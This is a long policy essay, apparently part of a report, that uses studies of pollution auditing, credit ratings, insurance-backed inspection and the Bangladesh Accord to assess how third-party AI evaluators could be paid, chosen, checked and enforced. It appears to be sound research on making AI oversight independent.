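In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit to the state regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its emissions. To try to limit the conflict of interest, the court required auditors to have technical qualifications and get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports.

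These safeguards achieved little. Factories reported paying about $480 for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half at random for a new system, in which they assigned each factory an auditor at random and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. The other factories stayed under the old system. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the new system's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received $700 per audit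 and the most accurate half received $1,050.

Near the end, the colleges also visited some factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with a second set in both groups. The table gives the share of airborne particle readings that were just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| Factories | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Colleges' readings just below the limit |
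|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, 7% of the auditors' readings for these particles were over the limit, compared with 59% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings. The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding auditors who were more honest.

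Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread) lower than the comparison group's. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings count for less. The worst polluters made almost all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

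Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. If nobody repeated the readings, a factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor. Factories that chose their own auditors would still prefer lenient ones, even if a central fund did the paying. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

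### Factory inspections and bond ratings

Two other studies found smaller effects, and neither assigned the payer at random. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 inspections of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. One large auditing company carried out all the inspections, looking for violations such as child labour and locked fire exits. Inspectors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand buying the goods paid (about 5.9 instead of 6.5).

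The study compared inspections of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories cannot explain this result. Brands usually decided who paid, and interviews indicated that they did not base the decision on a factory's record. But factories may have changed in other ways between inspections. Nobody repeated the inspections, so the study cannot show which count was more accurate.

Short and colleagues found that teams reported 4% fewer violations if one of their members had inspected the factory before, an effect about half as large as that of payment. Familiarity could also lead embedded evaluators to report fewer problems, since they may spend months in a developer's office.

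Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and a company with a better rating can usually borrow more cheaply. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P charged investors, and rose to match them after it began charging issuers.

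For bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise in S&P's ratings at about a fifth of a category, which saved issuers roughly 0.1 percentage points of interest. They found that S&P gave more generous ratings only where its conflict of interest was greater, such as for bonds likely to bring it higher fees.

Because Moody's rated the same bonds, a general change in the bond market cannot explain the rise. But the comparison does not show which agency's ratings were more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers, so the higher ratings may have been better informed. This is plausible because a company may share more confidential information with an agency it has hired. An AI inspector on good terms with a developer might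 similarly learn more than a hostile one.

Changing who pays may also just replace one conflict of interest with another. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that ratings can lean towards what the investors who pay for them prefer. Insurers or philanthropists who paid for AI inspections would also have preferences about the results.

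The bias was much worse in Gujarat than in the inspections of brands' suppliers. One possible reason is that Gujarat's factories both chose and paid their auditors, while brands usually arranged the inspections of their suppliers. The comparison is rough, because the countries and the measures of honesty differ, but it suggests that who chooses an inspector may matter more than who pays.

### Who pays and chooses AI evaluators

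AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, use outside assessments "where appropriate", which in practice leaves much to the developer's discretion. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators who see non-public information usually work under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence what evaluators examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

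Some evaluators charge for their work; Anthropic, for example, is paying Faculty. METR does not accept compensation for the evaluations it carries out with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It relies mainly on donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it does use a significant amount of free access to developers' models.

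METR's founder, Barnes, described a looser rule on donations in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, an undated series of posts. She wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of developers, except senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half its funding. She also wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and gave the free model access as an example.

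METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing fees, but it still needs developers to give it access, and this has made it less willing to challenge their redactions. An ordinary auditor who loses a client can look for another, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an evaluator that loses access to one loses a large part of its subject matter. A contract guaranteeing access for several years would therefore do more for METR's independence than a new source of funding.

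Evaluators' rights to publish have improved. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under a confidentiality agreement and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. METR did not want anyone to regard that work as an audit. Its current agreement with Anthropic gives it much more freedom to publish.

Career prospects also put pressure on inspectors. Barnes complained that METR struggled to recruit because of the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. An inspector who hopes to move to one of those companies for higher pay has a reason not to offend it, even if METR takes no money from it. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. Inspectors would probably need higher pay to accept that restriction.

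### Pooling the money and assigning inspectors

Central payment is probably the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a common fund, but one run by an independent body. Their version is safer because the Forum's members are the companies that need inspecting. If those companies controlled the grants, they could all benefit from favouring a lenient evaluator.

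The developers would also have to commit their contributions several years ahead. Otherwise the fund could end up like Meta's Oversight Board, which has its own trust but depends on Meta for new money.

A fund does not make inspectors independent if each developer still picks its own. Under the California and Illinois laws, for example, a developer that dislikes this year's report can hire a more lenient inspector next year. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that would prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. A stronger rule would have the fund choose the inspector and let the developer object only on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest or a security risk.

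Choosing evaluators at random would be difficult because AI evaluators are fewer and more specialised than Gujarat's auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. A random draw among AI evaluators could assign SecureBio's biologists to investigate whether a model deceives its developer. The fund could instead pick the best-qualified team, since the main aim is to take the choice away from the developer. But if only one team can do the job, the fund cannot easily threaten to replace it.

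Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex fields, where an auditor needs time to learn how a client works, but the supply-chain study gives reason to worry about long assignments. One compromise would be to assign an inspection organisation for three years and replace some of its inspectors each year.

### Repeating an AI test

Gujarat's colleges could measure the same pollutants in the same places and compare the results. Some AI tests can be checked in a similar way. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) covers tests that use repeatable methods and score answers without direct human judgement. A second evaluator could run these again fairly cheaply if the first had kept good records. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government,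 recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to repeat their work where feasible.

Two honest evaluators may still get different results. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input can produce different outputs, and that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. The second evaluator therefore needs a saved copy of the version the first one tested, and needs to repeat the tests enough times to average out random variation.

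Suppose a safeguard fails against 1% of attacks. An inspector who tries 100 attacks has about a 37% chance of seeing no failures. A second inspector who also tries 100 has about a 26% chance of seeing two or more. If the fund cut the first inspector's pay because the results differed, it would be punishing bad luck. With 10,000 attempts each, both inspectors would almost certainly find a failure rate close to 1%. That many attempts may be practical for an automated test, but not for experts who spend days devising each attack.

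Expert attacks are also hard to check by repeating them, because a second team that breaks a safeguard the first team passed may just be more skilled. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI fund could ask a few of a developer's engineers to weaken a safeguard in a test copy of a model. Inspectors who repeatedly missed such faults would lose work. The engineers might warn a favoured inspector, so the fund would have to limit who knew about the fault.

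For the example promise, it would make sense to link inspectors' pay to how accurately they report whether anyone ran the tests, but not to how they judge whether the tests were demanding enough, since honest inspectors could disagree about that.

Someone independent also has to do the second check. The engineering colleges that did it in Gujarat never competed for the audits they were checking, whereas AI evaluators may be one another's rivals or collaborators. Government AI institutes could do some of this work. Brundage and colleagues also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with power to revoke accreditation, similar to the body that oversees American accounting firms. Such a body could catch careless work, but American companies still hire and pay their own accountants under that system. Eleven years after Congress created the accounting body, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform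 that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

### Who acts on an honest report

Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could punish factories severely. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the power or water of about a tenth of the factories that later submitted audits. It used its harshest penalties mainly against extreme polluters. It issued a closure notice or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases where readings were up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where they were over ten times the limit. This probably explains why the dirtiest factories cleaned up and the others did not. If the regulator had ignored the new reports, better auditing might have had no effect on pollution.

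The regulator also made the experiment possible by requiring factories to use their assigned auditors. About three in ten factories still submitted no audit in a given year, even though the regulator could close them for this. A private fund cannot order a developer to admit an inspector, so the developer could refuse anyone with a reputation for being strict.

A contract could deal with this by blocking a release until an inspector chosen by the fund had confirmed the tests. Keeping the inspector out would then delay the release. Anthropic faces no such consequence under its current arrangement with METR. Illinois can at least fine a developer up to $3 million after a bad audit, but that threatens a company worth over a trillion dollars much less than losing electricity threatens a textile mill.

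## Have insurers made dangerous industries safer?

An honest inspection protects the public only if somebody acts on it, as the regulator in Gujarat could by closing a factory. Insurers have acted on their own inspections since the nineteenth century by raising premiums or refusing cover, and supporters of AI insurance often cite this history as evidence that insurance improves safety. Some of the history is impressive, but it is hard to tell how much insurers contributed, because they often entered an industry at the same time as new laws and better technology, and few studies have compared insured companies with similar uninsured ones.

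### Steam boilers

In the 1850s, a boiler exploded in the United States almost every four days, according to a company history by Munich Re, which now owns the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler (HSB). Many factory owners expected to lose a boiler and a worker or two. A group of young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, thought these losses could be reduced, and in 1866 some of them founded HSB to sell inspections and insurance together.

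In January 1871, its inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, according to HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023), which reprints a report from the time. The inspectors considered 163 of these defects dangerous, or about one for every six boilers, including 25 fractures and 14 burned plates. Owners who learned of a dangerous fracture could repair it before it killed anyone, so the inspections almost certainly prevented some explosions.

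It is much harder to say how many accidents boiler insurers prevented. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, from 1869, quotes the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler (HSB) as reporting slight damage to just one of the 2,500 boilers in its care that month. But HSB was selling policies, so it had a reason to make its record look good, and it could turn away the worst boilers. Owners who paid for inspections were probably also more careful than those who did not.

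National figures also don't show whether insurers made boilers safer. HSB's records for 1880, published in March 1881 in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, list 170 explosions that killed 259 people and injured 555. That is nearly twice as many explosions a year as Munich Re gives for the 1850s, even though HSB had been in business for 14 years. But American industry had many more boilers by then, and HSB may have kept a more complete count, so the average boiler could have become safer even as total explosions rose.

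Boiler explosions did become rare in the twentieth century, but by then governments had begun regulating boilers. Massachusetts introduced boiler rules in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people. In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a model code, which many states and cities wrote into law. Manufacturers were also making better steel, and factories were replacing steam engines with electric motors.

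Insurers also deserve some credit for the laws, because their inspectors had spent decades recording how boilers fail, and many states let those inspectors do the compulsory inspections. Most plausibly, insurers helped to show which precautions worked, and states then imposed them on owners who had never wanted a policy. The benefit may also have come more from inspection than from insurance. In 1855, steam users in Manchester, England, set up an inspection association that did not at first insure anyone.

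### Nuclear power

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the public became angry with the whole American nuclear industry. Its companies realised that one careless operator could ruin them all. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other" in his book of that name. Later in 1979 the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

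INPO inspects nuclear plants but does not insure them. Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other companies, typically spend about two weeks at a plant, watch the staff at work and grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The industry's chief executives see how their plants compare with everyone else's, but the public does not. Trout says INPO relies mostly on this peer pressure.

The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), adds a financial penalty by selling policies only to INPO members and using INPO's inspections in setting premiums. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up INPO and NEIL with its power to shut a plant or revoke its licence.

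INPO needed that support at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. It had complained for years, with little effect, about how Philadelphia Electric ran the plant. In March 1987 the NRC closed Peach Bottom after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the company's management, and the chief executive and chief operating officer soon left. Trout, citing Rees, writes that INPO orchestrated the removal of two such executives by leaking damning information to the NRC.

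It was remarkable that INPO, a private inspector, got a chief executive removed, which Anthropic's trustees have no direct power to do. But INPO succeeded only after the government had closed the plant. The case is much better evidence for peer inspection backed by a regulator than for insurance.

Since then, the rate of critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants has fallen by more than 90%, while each plant has produced more electricity. Trout credits insurers with much of this. The improvement is evidence against the fear that an industry's own inspectors must be useless. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Because all these changes affected every plant, there is no comparison group to show how much NEIL contributed.

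Insurers had also failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of ordinary insurance companies, already covered operators' liability for harm to the public. ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those with poor engineering ratings. Its ratings correlate with NRC reports and INPO's safety index, so they evidently reflect real differences between plants, but the correlation doesn't show that the surcharges made any plant safer.

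Trout takes the contrast between ANI and NEIL as a sign that mutuals work better than insurers owned by investors. But ANI and NEIL also cover different losses. NEIL mainly pays for damage to its members' own plants and for the cost of lost power, while ANI pays for harm to other people. A company already has a strong reason to protect its own reactor. An AI model that helps someone make a weapon could kill thousands of people without damaging anything the developer owns, so a developers' mutual would have to cover harm to other people, as ANI does, and work as hard as NEIL to prevent losses.

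A shared reputation can also encourage companies to be secretive. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and embarrassing evidence about both began to come out. Other nuclear companies pressed the two to settle, and they abruptly did.

### What nuclear insurers knew, and what they would pay

Nuclear insurers seem to have judged the danger better than the government. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government-commissioned report from 1975 had put the figure at once in 20,000 years. For an industry with 70 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies an accident about every six years, and the government report's implies one about every 286 years. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

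This is one of the best arguments for bringing insurers into AI, but it has two weaknesses. The 1981 study appeared after the Three Mile Island accident, which had not yet happened when the 1975 report was written. A high premium may also reflect an insurer's caution more than its knowledge, though that caution was still more useful than false confidence.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 shaped the nuclear insurance market. Nuclear companies would not build plants without affordable insurance, and insurers would not offer it. The Act made insurance compulsory, placed legal responsibility for an accident on the operator, and limited the total that victims could claim. The limit was originally $560 million, most of which the government would have paid, and is now about $16 billion. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) would pay the first $500 million, and the operators of all the country's reactors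 would have to contribute the rest after the accident.

Congress added that shared layer in 1975, which gave every operator a financial reason to care about the others' safety. But the operators founded INPO only after Three Mile Island. Trout explains the delay by arguing that a bill after a disaster motivates companies less than an annual premium does.

Once damages reach the $16 billion limit, a worse accident costs the operator and its insurers no more in compensation. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes a similar point about AI accidents large enough to bankrupt a developer. For nuclear accidents beyond the limit, the public depends on the NRC.

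### Police departments

Many American cities buy insurance against lawsuits over police misconduct. These policies often cover even deliberate acts such as assault, according to the law professor John Rappaport's summary of his research, *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016). Such broad cover could make cities careless, and Rappaport found that insurers respond by acting as private regulators in the name of preventing losses. They may, for example, arrange training for officers, Susie An reports in *Liability Insurance For Police May Benefit Citizens*.

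Insurers' strongest threat is to withdraw coverage. In 2010, the small city of Maywood, California, lost its insurance after a run of claims against its police. It disbanded the police department and paid the county sheriff to patrol instead. Few regulators could have forced such a drastic change so quickly.

Rappaport's research is qualitative, so it can explain how insurers influence the police but cannot measure how much misconduct they prevent. Many small departments receive no misconduct claims, so a year without claims after a training course is weak evidence that the course worked. A convincing test would follow many departments that switched to a stricter insurer and compare them with similar departments that did not.

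Insurers also have the least influence over the biggest police departments. LPE Project's *Insurance Risk and Democratic Police Reform* explains that large cities tend to insure themselves, though some buy commercial cover for unusually large judgments. About 30% of mid-sized cities buy policies directly from commercial insurers, and others join risk pools. Chicago, An's example of a large department without this type of insurance, can ignore an insurer's advice as Maywood could not. The richest AI developers are in much the same position as Chicago.

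### Cybersecurity

Cyber insurers face problems much closer to those that AI insurers would face, including fast-changing technology and intelligent attackers. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurers have tried for more than two decades to make their clients more secure, with little success.

Insurers have mostly relied on long questionnaires, which can show, for example, that a company uses multi-factor login, but often miss important details of how the system is set up. Because insurers cannot measure the risk properly, they usually base premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that spends more on security may save nothing on insurance. Better assessments exist, but brokers and clients dislike intrusive questions, and an insurer that insists on asking them may lose business to one that does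 not.

Many cyber insurers now require basic controls such as encryption and firewalls, but they often lack good evidence about which controls work best. Even their own claims files may not help, because the lawyers they hire after an attack sometimes avoid recording which safeguards the policyholder had in place.

Trout is more hopeful because insurers have moved to continuous scanning and now agree on requiring certain controls, such as software that monitors individual computers for signs of attack. These changes do improve how insurers work, but 2021 research he cites by Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham found that the industry's growing use of data and technology was largely symbolic and had changed insurers' behaviour very little.

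Cyber insurance has at least been profitable. Trout reports that in 2017, when the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, they paid out only 32.4% of what they collected in premiums. This share, the loss ratio, rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers failed to foresee a wave of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent staff home to work before companies could secure their systems.

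Whichever explanation is right, a low loss ratio doesn't show that clients became safer. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays $45 million in claims. If successful attacks double, it pays $90 million. If it then doubles its premiums, its loss ratio returns to 45%, although its clients suffer twice as many attacks. Trout reasonably uses loss ratios to argue that insurers can set premiums well enough overall, but he accepts that they are weak evidence of whether insurers can tell a careful client from a careless one.

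Relying on insurers may even have delayed better regulation. For years, American organisations generally had to report only breaches of personal data, so insurers knew little about other cyberattacks. In 2022, Congress passed a law to require companies that run critical infrastructure to report attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff think such reporting could have started twenty years earlier if regulators had not assumed that the private sector would collect the data.

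### Abraham and Schwarcz's objection

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that admirers of insurance often credit it with repairing damage it caused. Their article directly challenges the case that *Outsourcing Regulation* made for insurers as substitutes for government.

Suppose an uninsured industry has 100 accidents a year. Its companies buy insurance, become less careful, and have 130. The insurers then send inspectors, who bring the number down to 110. The insurers can truthfully advertise that their inspectors prevent 20 accidents a year, but the industry still has ten more than it had without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz call this kind of success damage control and say it does not amount to regulation.

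They think insurers seldom have enough reason to go further. If an insurer pays for research into a new safeguard, its rivals may offer lower premiums to the clients it has made safer. Those clients may also decide they need less cover. Insurers often lack information too, since clients usually know far more about their own operations.

Some of the best statistical evidence for insurers does not answer this objection, because it shows that careful insurance is better than careless insurance, not that it is better than no insurance. In 2011, Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied leaks from underground fuel tanks after one American state closed its public clean-up fund and left tank owners to buy private insurance. They found that costly leaks fell by more than 20%. This is stronger evidence than anything from boilers or police departments, but it compares private insurance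 with a public scheme that also paid for accidents. A study of American drivers found that those who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer, but they already had insurance.

Trout replies that insurance's effect on safety depends on the market, and the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses. Trout also acknowledges that insurance can make things worse, citing research in which companies with pollution insurance seemed to take less care over small, frequent releases. The results were better for rare, expensive accidents such as oil spills.

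He expects insurers to do most when they face little competition, because they then keep more of the benefit of their research. Studies of Swiss building insurance, for instance, found that public monopolies spent more on prevention than insurers that faced competition. Good information about losses matters because insurers tend to handle dangers they have noticed much better than ones they have not. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers commonly included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies for no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion.

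When legal liability is large and clear, clients have a reason to buy cover and insurers have a reason to prevent claims. After American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. New machinery and labour laws probably account for some of that fall. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on a California policy report, argues that insurance probably will not work at all without liability.

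### How frontier AI scores

The table applies Trout's conditions to two of the industries above and to frontier AI. It adds one condition that the police cases suggest, which is whether clients can manage without the insurance.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Cybersecurity | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated insurance market | Yes | No | Not yet, though there are few developers to insure |
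| Good information about losses | Few disasters, but extensive inspection records | Poor for most attacks | Poor for catastrophes, though insurers can test models |
| Large, clear liability | Clear, with a limit of about $16 billion | Varies, and lawyers can often reduce it | Potentially huge, but unsettled |
| Clients need the cover | Yes, by law | Often, to win business | Not for catastrophes |

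Frontier AI does best on the first condition. Insurers told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more of their attention than smaller ones, and a handful of developers could each need a policy many times that size. But no insurer specialises in these developers. They could create one by forming a mutual. Federal law protects insurers from many antitrust claims but does not protect boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to admit a developer. To threaten members with expulsion, it would need clear rules and evidence that a member had broken them.

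Insurers have worse information about the harm AI models do. Everyone can see when a self-driving car crashes, but Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the victim of a computer attack may never learn that an AI model helped to write the malicious code. An insurer can test whether a model is able to write such code, but testing won't show how often criminals use it to do so. Reports of near misses would help. INPO circulates them among nuclear plants, and the investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in produced something similar, but only because OpenAI invited it. Regular reports to a common body would be far more useful.

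Liability is the hardest condition to assess. A developer could face enormous claims, but courts have not settled who is responsible when a criminal misuses a model, or what counts as reasonable care in training one. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that stricter liability would make many AI systems safer, because insurers might respond by hiring lawyers and demanding token safeguards. Insurance may still need liability to work, even if liability alone is not enough.

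Frontier AI falls furthest short on the last condition. A nuclear operator that lost its compulsory insurance could not lawfully run its reactor, and Maywood could not keep its police force without insurance. The largest AI developers, however, already release models largely without insurance against catastrophe.

For now, an insurer that tried to enforce a developer's safety promises would face conditions much more like those in cyber insurance than those in nuclear power. A mutual insurer and compulsory coverage would bring AI closer to the nuclear model. But the nuclear companies that founded INPO already had a federal regulator that could close their plants, and at Peach Bottom INPO got the changes it wanted only after the regulator had shut the plant.

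## Can a signed promise be enforced against an unwilling company?

INPO, the nuclear industry's private inspector, could rely on a federal regulator when a company ignored it. An enforcer whose only power comes from a contract has to ask a court or arbitrator to make the company obey, and the law must first allow it to bring a claim. The best evidence that this can work comes from Bangladesh, where two trade union federations took global fashion brands to arbitration over unsafe factories.

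### Who can bring a claim

An inspection firm can sue a developer that breaks its contract with the firm, but members of the public usually cannot, even if the contract exists to protect them. American courts let outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties meant to benefit those outsiders in particular. For example, the beneficiary of a life insurance policy can sue the insurer, although only the policyholder signed. But a promise to test AI models benefits practically everyone, and judges are reluctant to conclude that two companies meant to let everyone sue. Many commercial contracts also expressly rule out such claims.

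In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), workers at Walmart's foreign suppliers, including some in Bangladesh, argued that Walmart had failed to monitor their factories properly. Walmart's supply contracts set labour standards and let it inspect the factories. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because Walmart had reserved a right to inspect without promising to use it. Similarly, a right to audit an AI developer would probably not oblige an insurer to carry out audits.

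The parties can give a named outsider, such as a safety non-profit, the right to enforce the promise. But they can often change or cancel that right before the outsider has relied on it. The non-profit's right is more secure if it signs the contract itself and nobody can amend the contract without its consent.

Delaware trust law is similarly flexible and lets the deed of a purpose trust specify who may enforce it. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic's deed names the company and certain groups of stockholders, but it could have named a safety organisation too. The trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware institution whose narrow powers are meant to keep the trust under Delaware law, not to police the other trustees. An attorney general can usually sue to enforce a charitable trust but has no such general role over a private purpose trust.

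In a Delaware public benefit corporation, only stockholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the company's purpose. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's listing made it much easier to qualify, because 2% of the company would cost about $28 billion at the offer price, while $2 million is about 24,100 shares.

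Such an investor would probably still lose. Delaware law protects directors whose decision was informed and free of conflicts of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Directors who knew that a safeguard was untested, but released the model because a rival was about to release its own, might well be protected. A judge would have much less reason to defer to the directors if a contract plainly forbade the release.

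### Factory audits before Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Huge cracks had appeared beforehand. Ashwin, Kabeer and Alexander write on LSE Blogs that other employees left the building, while the garment workers fled at first but had to go back in.

Brands had been auditing their suppliers for years. According to Intengine's *Bangladesh Accord Member*, many had audited a factory at Rana Plaza only months before the collapse. But auditors examine only what their assignment covers. Loblaw, a Canadian retailer, had hired the inspection firm Bureau Veritas to audit a factory in the building, but not to inspect the building's structure. Survivors and victims' families later sued both companies in Ontario and lost.

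Campaigners had already proposed a binding alternative. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, Gap helped to shape the text, but announced in October 2012 that it would rely on its own programme. PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, and the German retailer Tchibo signed, but the plan needed four companies to take effect, and enough signed only after the disaster in Bangladesh. The AI supervisors that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would depend on a similar threshold.

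### What the brands signed

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) was a five-year contract between clothing companies and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. Dollars & Sense's *After Horror, Change?* reports that 151 companies signed, and that they bought from 1,639 of the country's 3,498 export factories. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* notes that Walmart and Gap declined to sign.

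Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on a steering committee, and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, chose the committee's neutral chair. The committee appointed a chief inspector, who could not also work for a brand, a union or a factory. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's visits or reports unless there was clear evidence of wrongdoing or incompetence. A brand could keep its own inspection programme, but the chief inspector's team had to visit each covered factory at least once.

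| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| First inspection of each factory | Within two years, if reasonably possible |
| Report to the factory, brands and worker representatives | Two weeks after the inspection |
| Publication of the report | Within six weeks |
| Warning of a severe and imminent danger | Immediately |
| Committee's decision on a dispute | 21 days |

Brands had to make their suppliers carry out repairs on a fixed schedule. If a supplier refused, the brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it. Workers could refuse to enter a building they reasonably thought unsafe, and factories that closed for repairs had to keep paying them for up to six months.

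Each brand paid up to $500,000 a year towards the programme, depending on how much it bought from Bangladesh. The brands also promised to negotiate prices that would let factories afford the repairs and, if commercially viable, to maintain their orders from major suppliers for two years.

Either side could appeal the committee's decision to binding arbitration. The winner could then enforce the award in the courts of the other side's home country, under a treaty that most countries have joined. The unions had these rights because they had signed the agreement, but individual workers had no such rights.

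### Two cases against brands

By January 2018, inspectors had visited more than 1,800 factories and identified over 118,500 hazards, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). Factories had fixed 83% of the hazards found in the first round of inspections, but only 500 had completed at least 90% of their repairs, with four months left before the Accord expired.

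The unions had begun arbitration against two brands in 2016. They argued that the brands had neither made suppliers meet repair deadlines nor ensured that suppliers could afford the work. When they filed the second case, none of that brand's known suppliers had finished its repairs. Some lacked fire alarms, sprinklers or fire doors.

Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018. The second brand agreed to put $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, an average of about $13,000 each, and $300,000 into a fund for the unions' work with supply-chain workers. One of its suppliers had raised its share of completed repairs from about 50% to over 90% in the year after the unions filed, though many others were still near 50%. The first brand's payment is not public. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) reports that both brands met the terms of their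 settlements.

The unions won money and probably some faster repairs, but they did not get a ruling that either brand had broken the Accord. The tribunal also kept the brands' names secret, so their customers could not react. Lawyers from Covington & Burling represented the unions for free, and a small non-profit without such help might not have been able to bring the cases.

The process was slow. The unions filed the first case in July 2016, but the three arbitrators were not in place until February 2017, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018). They did not rule until September that they could hear the claims. *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, a study of the cases, notes that the arbitration clause did not address key issues. The 2018 version of the Accord named a court to administer disputes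 and a city for the arbitrations.

### How much the Accord achieved

The Accord's effects are hard to separate from those of other changes after Rana Plaza, including a higher minimum wage and the Alliance, a less binding programme set up by American buyers. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) compared garment workers with workers in industries that had followed similar trends before the collapse. An index of garment workers' conditions, including health and safety, improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Women's wages rose at first, but by 2016 they were 20–25% lower than the comparison predicted.

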